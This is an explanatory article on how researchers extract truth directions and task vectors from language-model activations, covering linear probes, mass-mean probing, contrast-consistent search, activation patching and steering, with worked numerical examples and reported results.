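# Truth Directions and In-Context Task Vectors in Language Models

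## Activations, directions and in-context learning

Truth directions and task vectors are vectors (lists of numbers) that researchers have extracted from the internal states of large language models. A truth direction is an axis along which a model's internal states for true statements are separated from its states for false ones, so a short calculation can distinguish "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Japan". A task vector is an internal state that a model computes from a few worked examples, such as pairs of French and English words. When researchers copy it into a second run that contains no examples, the model often still performs the task. Both are relevant to how a network trained to predict text comes to represent abstractions such as truth or the task of translating into English.

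### From a sentence to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "The city of Paris is in France." becomes roughly eight tokens, counting the full stop. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, from a learned table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights are set in training and then stay fixed. Activation sizes vary a good deal between models. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers.

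No layer starts afresh. Each computes an update and adds it to what was already there, a rule that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write (in slightly different notation) as

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the activation of token i after layer ℓ, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Only the attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier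 positions and copies information from them into the current one. Because heads have no access to later positions, only the last token's activation can contain information from the whole text. After the final layer, the model converts each activation into a probability for every token that might come next.

Geva and colleagues studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete factual sentences like the Paris one. They found that the early MLPs add information associated with the subject to the activation at its last token, which here is "Paris". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 words that this activation most strongly promoted were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". At "in", the model has to predict a country, and heads in the middle and upper layers retrieve it. When Geva and colleagues blocked those layers from passing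 information from the subject's tokens to the last position, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

The text then continues with "France" and a full stop. The full stop carries no geographical information itself, but its position has access to the complete claim, and models tend to gather information about a clause on neutral tokens like this one. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in film reviews. Deleting the information about sentiment at every position reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying the reviews by 76%, and deleting it only at the commas reduced it by 36%. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) observed the same pattern with factual statements. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model family from Meta, and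 looked for information about a statement's truth in the activation over the full stop at layer 15.

### Scores from activations

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A linear function of an activation h, written w·h + b, multiplies each number in h by a weight from the list w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A linear probe classifies an activation by whether this sum is positive or negative. Training a probe means choosing w and b from labelled activations, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The list w also defines a direction in the space. When w has length 1, w·h is the position of h along that direction, called its projection.

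A two-dimensional example shows this. It uses w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, b = −3, and the invented activations below for four statements.

| Statement | h | w·h | w·h + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paris is in France (true) | (4, 2) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2. Tokyo is in Japan (true) | (1, 5) | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 3. Paris is in Japan (false) | (3, 0) | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| 4. Tokyo is in France (false) | (−2, 3) | 1.2 | −1.8 |

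Neither coordinate alone separates true from false. Statement 2 has a lower first coordinate than statement 3, and statement 1 has a lower second coordinate than statement 4. The weighted sum of the two coordinates separates the true statements from the false ones. Differences at right angles to w don't affect the probe's score, so statements 1 and 2 get nearly the same score even though they lie far apart in the plane, as statements about different cities might well do.

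Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity near 0, so even a moderate value is unlikely to arise by chance.

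Researchers often compare probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true item a higher score than a random false one. The AUROC in the table is 1 because both true statements score higher than both false ones. If statement 4 had projected to 4.3, three of the four true–false pairs would still be in the right order, and the AUROC would be 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. The constant b does not affect the AUROC because it shifts all scores equally. An AUROC near 0 means the direction separates the two classes almost perfectly, but with the sign reversed.

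### The linear representation hypothesis

A weighted sum is one of the simplest tools one could apply to a network, so its success needs explaining. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent properties of their input as directions.

The idea that directions carry meaning comes from work on word vectors. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that, in the word vectors learned by a small neural language model, pairs of words with the same relation tend to differ by the same vector. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", the best vectors gave the right word almost 40% of the time, while random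 guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time. The pattern is less consistent than the "queen" example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogies of this kind but scored below 30% on a larger and more varied test.

The usual formulation for modern models comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which proposes that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that this holds for all features a network uses, from a weak version, that it holds for some. The strong version is false, because some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute, because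 its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset in every such claim. The choice of feature can matter a lot. In a network that learned the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece was the current player's or the opponent's reached 99%.

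Researchers have also used "linear" in different senses. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, list three: the offsets between matched words (king and queen, man and woman) share a direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They tested the shared-offset sense on 27 concepts, including gender, plural nouns and pairs of languages, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. It held for all of them except the relation between a thing and its parts.

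### What a probe leaves open

A probe that scores well shows that a property can be read off an activation with a weighted sum. It does not show that the model uses the probe's direction when it computes its output, or that adding a vector along that direction changes the model's behaviour, though both claims are often made alongside the first.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) warned that probing does not show whether the recovered property affects the model's prediction. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) raises this concern for models that handle images as well as text. The final step, which picks the next word, might rely on some other encoding instead of the probe's directions.

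Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and measures how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two correctly labelled statements, followed by "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:", and stored every activation. They then changed "Toronto" to "Chicago", which makes the statement false, and reran the prompt many times, each time swapping in a single stored activation and recording how far the model's preference shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. The swaps that mattered were over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer is already formed. They went on to search for a truth direction in the activations over the end of the statement and its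 full stop.

Swapping a whole activation is an imprecise test of one direction, because the swap also replaces everything else in the activation. Tigges and colleagues also used a variant that replaces only the component along the direction of interest. In the invented example, patching from statement 1 into statement 3 along w would add 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 0). This would raise the projection onto w from 1.8 to 4.0 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

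Steering tests the claim about behaviour. While the model runs, it replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets the strength. Park and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the words "Long live the", for which the most likely next word was "king", and added a male-to-female vector at the last layer. As they raised α to 0.4, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

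Successful steering is limited evidence of how a model normally works, because a large enough addition can push an activation somewhere that no normal text would put it. Tigges and colleagues, who steered film reviews from positive to negative, had this concern about their own result, but were somewhat reassured that the change was smooth and agreed with patching. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and argues that probes and steering vectors both track the model's answers, and track concepts only where those match the answers.

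Two directions can also classify statements about equally well but differ in how well they steer the model. Marks and Tegmark trained two probes on the same statements about cities, one by logistic regression and one by mass-mean probing, which takes the difference between the average true and the average false activation. The two classified a new set of statements about Spanish vocabulary about equally well. They then added each direction to the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B and measured the effect on the model's labels. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mass-mean direction 0.77.

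*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) draws a distinction that makes such a gap less surprising. A probe's weights and a vector to be added are both lists of the same length, but they are different kinds of object. Suppose someone doubled the first coordinate of every activation in the example and adjusted the model's later weights so that its outputs stayed the same. To give the same scores as before, the probe's weights would have to change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.8), while the step from statement 3 to statement 1 would change from (1, 2) to (2, 2). The first coordinate halves in the probe but doubles in the step, so there is no general reason why the best list for reading should also be the best list for adding. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable way of measuring angles and lengths reconciles the two. However, their proof concerns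 the last layer, and as Lee and colleagues point out, experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

### In-context learning

In in-context learning, a language model performs a task shown by examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In an example from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), a model given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" can produce "Yellow", although the prompt contains no instruction to name a colour. Each input–output pair is a demonstration, and the final input, here "Corn", is the query.

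The model might do this without forming a separate representation of the task. For instance, it could compare corn directly with apple and lime and adapt the answer for whichever is closer. Hendel and colleagues proposed a simpler mechanism, in which the earlier layers compress the demonstrations into a single vector at the last arrow and the later layers apply that vector to the query. To test this, they ran a model on the demonstrations with an irrelevant query, "Plum", and saved the activation at the last arrow from an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and patched in the saved activation at the same layer and position. If the model still outputs "Yellow", the vector has supplied the task, since the second run contained no demonstrations. They called it a task vector, a term already used in model editing for a direction in the space of a model's weights.

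A truth probe converts an activation into a score without changing the model's output. Researchers insert a task vector into the model and test whether the output changes in the right way. Doubling the length of a truth direction does not change how it ranks statements, but a task vector in the form that Hendel and colleagues used is an entire activation, with a particular length and whatever other information the model held at that position. Researchers can also add a truth direction to activations, as Marks and Tegmark did, but this is steering, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that it will work.

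## How a truth direction is extracted

All methods for extracting a truth direction start from stored activations, one per statement. Most also need every statement to be labeled true or false. Contrast-consistent search doesn't need labels, which would make it useful for questions whose answers nobody knows, but without labels it is hard to be sure that the direction it returns is related to truth.

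### A nonlinear classifier

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built a dataset of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For five topics, they filled in sentences from tables of facts ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false versions by taking the value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the sentences and two people checked them. Azaria and Mitchell then ran OPT-6.7b and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on every sentence and stored the activation at the final word.

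Their classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. At each model's best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2. When they gave OPT-6.7b three labelled examples and asked it whether a sentence was true, it was right only 54% of the time. The same classifier trained on the outputs of BERT, an older language model, also reached 54%, so the wording of the sentences probably revealed little about whether they were true.

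The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote. Its accuracy was 64% at best, partly because it labelled about 70% of the sentences true when only half were. It ranked them better than that accuracy suggests, with an AUROC of 0.76, and accuracy rose to 71% when Azaria and Mitchell reset the threshold using some of the new sentences.

*LUMOS* (2026) still uses the method for multiple-choice questions, scoring the question together with each of the four answers and choosing the answer with the highest score. But the method does not produce a truth direction. The classifier's hidden layers bend the boundary between true and false, so there is no single list of weights to compare with another direction or add to an activation.

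### Logistic regression and the mass-mean probe

Without the hidden layers, the classifier is a linear probe. Logistic regression computes the probability that a statement is true as

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. If some direction separates the training statements perfectly, w keeps growing in length, and its direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

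The mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark needs no training. Its direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The score of a new activation x is θᵀx, which is another way of writing the dot product θ·x. A corrected version, known in statistics as linear discriminant analysis, uses the score θᵀΣ⁻¹x. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's own mean, so it records how much statements vary for reasons other than truth. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which this other variation is large. Marks and Tegmark proved that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, Σ⁻¹θ points the same way as the logistic-regression direction. They used the correction only on new statements from the dataset that had supplied the means, since another dataset may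 vary in other ways.

In an invented example that illustrates the correction, each activation has two coordinates and is the sum of a truth part and a topic part. The truth part is (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. The topic part is (1, 1) for one topic and (−1, −1) for the other.

| Activation | Label | Topic | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
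| (2, 1) | true | A | 4 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | true | B | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | false | A | 0 | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | false | B | −4 | −1 |

The true points have mean (1, 0) and the false points have mean (−1, 0), so the difference is θ = (2, 0). This direction gives a true statement about topic B and a false one about topic A the same score, because topic also affects the first coordinate. The direction (1, −1) is at right angles to the topic's contribution, so topic doesn't affect the score. Both true points score 1 and both false points score −1. Logistic regression approaches this direction.

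The corrected mass-mean probe also finds the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the class means leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in each class, so every entry of Σ is 1. This Σ has no inverse, because the points within a class do not vary along (1, −1). Σ also has no inverse for real data whenever there are fewer statements than coordinates. The usual fix is to add a small number ε to the diagonal of Σ. Σ⁻¹θ is then a multiple of (1 + ε, −1), which approaches (1, −1) as ε shrinks.

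### Reading a property and changing it

Adding (2, 0) to the activation of each false statement gives the activation of a true statement on the same topic. (0, 1) becomes (2, 1), and (−2, −1) becomes (0, −1). Adding the best separator, (1, −1), instead gives (1, 0) and (−1, −2). A probe along (1, −1) scores both of these as true, but no statement in the example has either activation, and no multiple of (1, −1) leads from a false point to a true one.

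Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish between classification and intervention, two goals that people often treat as one. Classification needs the vector n at right angles to the boundary between the classes. Intervention needs the vector t that leads from an activation to its counterpart with the opposite truth value, so that x⁺ = x⁻ + αt for some number α. The two vectors point the same way if the model represents everything else at right angles to t, but otherwise they can point in different directions. This would explain the gap between the logistic-regression and mass-mean directions in the steering experiment on LLaMA-2-13B.

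The mean difference is a good direction for changing the truth value only if the dataset is balanced, as in the example, where each topic occurs equally often among the true and false statements. If the dataset contained only (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the mean difference would be (4, 2), and adding it would change the topic along with the truth value.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are unreliable when the people supplying them make mistakes or do not know the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing labels with a logical property of truth, that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

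1. Turn each yes–no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both and store the activations. Then subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and do the same for "No". This removes the average effect of the word itself.
3. Train a linear probe p, of the same form as in logistic regression, to make the loss below as small as possible on average.
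4. Answer "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

The loss for one pair is

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, is meant to prevent this. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.49 + 0.64.

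The four points of the example can serve as contrast pairs. Let (2, 1) and (−2, −1) be the "Yes" activations, and let (0, 1) and (0, −1) be the matching "No" activations. Both groups have mean zero. The consistency loss is zero only if θ is perpendicular to the sum of each pair. The sums are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so θ must be a multiple of (1, −1), and CCS finds the best separator without labels. However, it cannot distinguish (1, −1) from (−1, 1), since a probe that scores every false answer highly is just as consistent and confident. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also outlined a way to find the sign from statements joined by "and".

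CCS was tested on six models and ten datasets of questions, reviews and short texts. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had seen most of the datasets in training), its accuracy was 71.2%. Asking the models directly, with the threshold set so that half the answers came out each way, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7%. On GPT-J, the one model with the decoder-only design now standard for chatbots, CCS scored only 61.7%, compared with 56.0% for asking directly and 78.1% for logistic regression. CCS also transferred well between datasets. When trained only on Amazon reviews, it averaged 71.8% on the others.

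Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS still works when a model's answers are wrong, by putting a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop. CCS was less robust when it used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that writes the answer, with its accuracy falling from 81.0% to 73.5%.

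They also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference x⁺ − x⁻ for every pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their first principal component. This method doesn't use consistency, yet its average accuracy was 70.1%, barely below that of CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature in language models. The result also raises the possibility that CCS works because of this prominence rather than because of consistency.

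### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth. For any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can assign p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A second theorem shows that a given probe can be changed to produce any set of answers without changing the loss, by replacing p with 1 − p on both members of every pair where the probe's answer differs from the chosen one. This theorem uses a version of the confidence loss that treats 0 and 1 alike.

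Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems leave open whether a linear probe on real activations would ever settle on such a property, but their experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, show that it can. In one experiment, the task was to say whether a film review was positive, and they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Principal components and ordinary clustering separated the prompts by the random word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

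In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and the probe had to classify new texts by topic. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate here. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, telling the model to interpret questions literally raised the probes' accuracy, though such an instruction should not affect a method that detects what the model knows.

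CCS can pick up "Banana" even though the word ends both members of a pair. A probe for the word alone would give both members the same probability, so the consistency loss would be high. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how CCS can still pick it up in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" shifts the activation by d₁ if the prompt ends in "Banana" and by d₂ if it ends in "Shed". Subtracting the group means removes the average shift, (d₁ + d₂)/2. That leaves (d₁ − d₂)/2 in the Banana pairs and its opposite in the Shed pairs. A probe along this remainder gives the members of each pair opposite scores, which keeps the consistency loss low, but which member scores higher depends on the random word.

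The explanation suggests fixing the problem by grouping similar pairs and subtracting the means within each group. In the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 with random words and from 0.56 to 0.77 with Alice's opinion. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94 and 0.85 respectively, so the information was already present. Laurito and colleagues also found the original problem milder than reported. They could not reproduce the experiment about companies in any of three models, and only a few CCS probes in Mistral followed Alice's stated opinion. But their method did not address sensitivity to the prompt.

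Researchers also disagree about whether better consistency conditions could make the approach work. Burns argued that only a few features would behave as truth does, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, arguing that predicting internet text requires representing what many people and groups believe, and that each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. That seems right to the extent that models do represent such beliefs, but their experiments are weak evidence that models do. As they point out, the probe that seemed to predict Alice's opinion may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

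Schouten and Bloem tested the two halves of the loss separately. On statements about cities, probes trained on the confidence loss alone had an average accuracy of 98%, and those trained on the consistency loss alone 70%. The confidence loss rewards large projections, which biases the probe towards prominent features, meaning directions in which activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem propose looking for directions along which the sums x⁺ + x⁻ vary little compared with the activations themselves. This is an eigenvalue problem, and solving it exactly gives a ranked list of directions. The results of CCS, by contrast, depend on its random starting weights, and on one dataset of sentence pairs its accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

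The ranked list helps diagnose failures such as the one on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, where CCS did little better than chance. The top direction there separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. However, the method does not separate the direction for reading truth from the direction for changing it. Schouten and Bloem set up one equation for n and another for t and found that both have the same solutions. For the four example points, the version based on differences in variance gives roughly (1, −0.62), a compromise between the best separator and the best vector to add.

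Prominent features other than truth still interfere with these methods in newer models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added distractions to maths problems and tested methods that had no correct labels for the task on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation lowered it by at most about 5 and a change of tense by about 2. On politicians' statements, almost every method tracked political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about correctness. This included probes trained with labels on an easier task, so the problem also affects methods other than CCS. Combining many principal components worked better on these statements, but no method was reliable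 across all the tests, and trying the clustering remedy did not change the overall conclusion.

Even CCS needs some human judgement about the data, because, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, someone still has to construct datasets with clear positive and negative cases. The evidence so far suggests that CCS finds truth when the statements in each pair differ mainly in whether they are true, and ensuring this requires much of the knowledge that the method was meant to replace.

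### Choosing the token and the layer

Researchers usually take the activation at the last token because it can encode information from the whole statement. But the activation over a statement's last word also reflects which word it is. Marks and Tegmark found that these activations sometimes clustered by word, with all the statements ending in "China" together, so they used the activation over the full stop instead.

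Whether the answer word or the full stop works better depends on the dataset. In LLaMA-2-7B, Schouten and Bloem found that CCS was more accurate at the answer word for comparisons of numbers (100% against 91%) and at the full stop for the dataset of sentence pairs (85% against 71%). The choice of position can also change which feature is most prominent. For statements about cities, the first principal component of the pair differences was 99% accurate at the answer word. At the full stop, the first component was 51% accurate and the second was 97% accurate.

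Researchers usually choose a layer by trying several. Azaria and Mitchell compared five of the 32 layers in each model. Layer 16 worked best for LLaMA-2 and layer 20 for OPT-6.7b, but layer 28 worked best on sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. They had no explanation for this difference. Burns and colleagues used the last layer for simplicity, although middle layers did better in two of their models. Laurito and colleagues chose layer 24 of 32 after getting better results from the second half of the network in preliminary tests.

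Picking the layer with the best test score would overstate a probe's accuracy, since some layer will do well by luck. *LUMOS* therefore uses the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate set of statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trains classifiers with and without hidden layers, and selects the model layer by cross-validation, in which each part of the training data serves in turn as the test set. Both procedures need labels. Canavan and colleagues also needed labels to choose the layer where CCS had worked best on the unaltered maths problems, even though CCS itself uses none. When Burns and colleagues had to choose between two parts of a model, they avoided using labels by taking the part where CCS generally reached the lower loss, but a low loss does not guarantee that the probe has found truth.

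## Evidence from simple facts, and what interventions change

A probe that separates true from false statements in one dataset may be detecting something else that differs between them, such as how familiar the wording is. Marks and Tegmark addressed this with several sets of simple statements that differ in subject and structure. They ran the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 on these statements and tested whether a direction found in one set also separated true from false statements in the others. They then added the directions to the models' activations to see whether the answers changed.

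### Statements and controls

The first set contains statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "The city of Baghdad is in China". Other statements give the meaning of a Spanish word or use "larger" or "smaller" to compare two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Marks and Tegmark also negated the statements about cities and Spanish words with "not" and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or".

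Much of the dataset construction guards against shortcuts. For false statements, they drew each country about as often as it occurs in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is not especially likely to be true. In the "and" set, each half is true with probability 1/√2, independently of the other, so half of the combined statements are true. As harder tests, they used three messier sets from earlier work, with claims such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" (labelled true).

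The most worrying shortcut is likelihood, since language models are trained to predict likely text. The truth of the Spanish translations correlates at 0.95 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them, and the correlation for cities is 0.85. Negation reverses the relationship, because "France" is the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the sentence false. The correlations for the negated sets are −0.89 and −0.63, so a probe that detected only likely text would do badly on them.

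Marks and Tegmark also built a control set of 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending with either the most likely or the 100th most likely token according to LLaMA-13B. A probe trained on this set learns about likelihood without seeing any true or false claims.

The activations came from the end of each statement, where patching had affected the model's answer in the experiment described earlier. That pattern was clear in the 7B and 13B models. In the 70B model, it appeared for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations.

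### Plots and transfer

Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations along their top two principal components, a method that uses no labels. In the 13B and 70B models, the true and false statements in the curated sets formed visibly separate groups. The top component for the cities set also separated true from false statements in other sets, including messier ones.

True and false statements did not always separate along the same direction across datasets. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" comparisons, but in the 70B model they separated along the same direction. For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions were roughly at right angles in layer 12 of the 13B model.

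Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and a second feature, which might be close association, such as that between Paris and France. Association correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. If truth contributes a vector t and association a vector a, true and false affirmative statements separate along t + a, and negated ones along t − a. The dot product of these directions is |t|² − |a|², so they are roughly opposite when association dominates, at right angles when the two contributions are equally large, and roughly aligned when truth dominates. Averaging the directions leaves only t, which is a reason to train probes on statements together with their opposites.

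Training probes on statements and their opposites improved transfer to other datasets. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, accuracy improved mostly on negated Spanish translations. Adding "smaller" statements to "larger" ones also helped, although both are very unlike the other datasets. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on these number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, whether they used logistic regression, mass-mean probing or CCS. Statements about numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common besides being true or false, so this is good evidence that the larger models represent something general.

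Truth probes must be using more than likelihood, because control probes trained on likely and unlikely text did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on some sets where likely statements tend to be false. Truth probes may still be detecting whether a claim is widely believed or easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark say they cannot distinguish these properties from truth with their simple statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists likelihood as a possible confound when such probes are applied to plausible falsehoods, but it also found that the direction separating falsehoods believed in a past era from other falsehoods was nearly at right angles to the truth direction.

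### The normalised indirect effect

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark gave them a prompt with two labelled Spanish translations, followed by a third translation and "This statement is:". They recorded PD, the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, averaged over the true statements (PD⁺) and over the false ones (PD⁻). They then added a direction to the activations at the end of each false statement and measured the new average, PD⁻*. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is

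NIE = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

Suppose PD is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the PD of false statements to 0.42. The NIE is then 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. This is the scale used earlier to compare steering directions, where 0 means no effect, 1 means a complete switch, and values above 1 are possible. For the reverse test, the researchers subtracted the direction from true statements and swapped the plus and minus signs in the formula.

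| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
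| | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mass-mean direction had much larger effects than the others in the 13B model, although all three methods classified these translations about equally well. In the 70B model, mass-mean still had the largest effect in every false-to-true test, for instance 0.81 against 0.61 and 0.55 after training on cities and their negations. In the true-to-false tests, the methods had roughly equal effects, except when the training data was likely text. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result in *MURANO*. Using the mass-mean direction trained on cities and their negations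 in the 13B model, they obtained 0.88 and 0.98, against the original 0.85 and 0.97. Their probe accuracies matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points.

Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it once would raise the probe's score for the average false statement to that of the average true one. For the mass-mean probe, the scaled vector is θ, the full difference between the two averages. For a direction at an angle φ to θ, the vector has length |θ| cos φ, which is shorter, so mass-mean's advantage could come partly from adding a longer vector. Marks and Tegmark also added the vector at several successive layers (8 to 14 in the 13B model). The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the total shift can be several times the difference between an average false and an average true statement.

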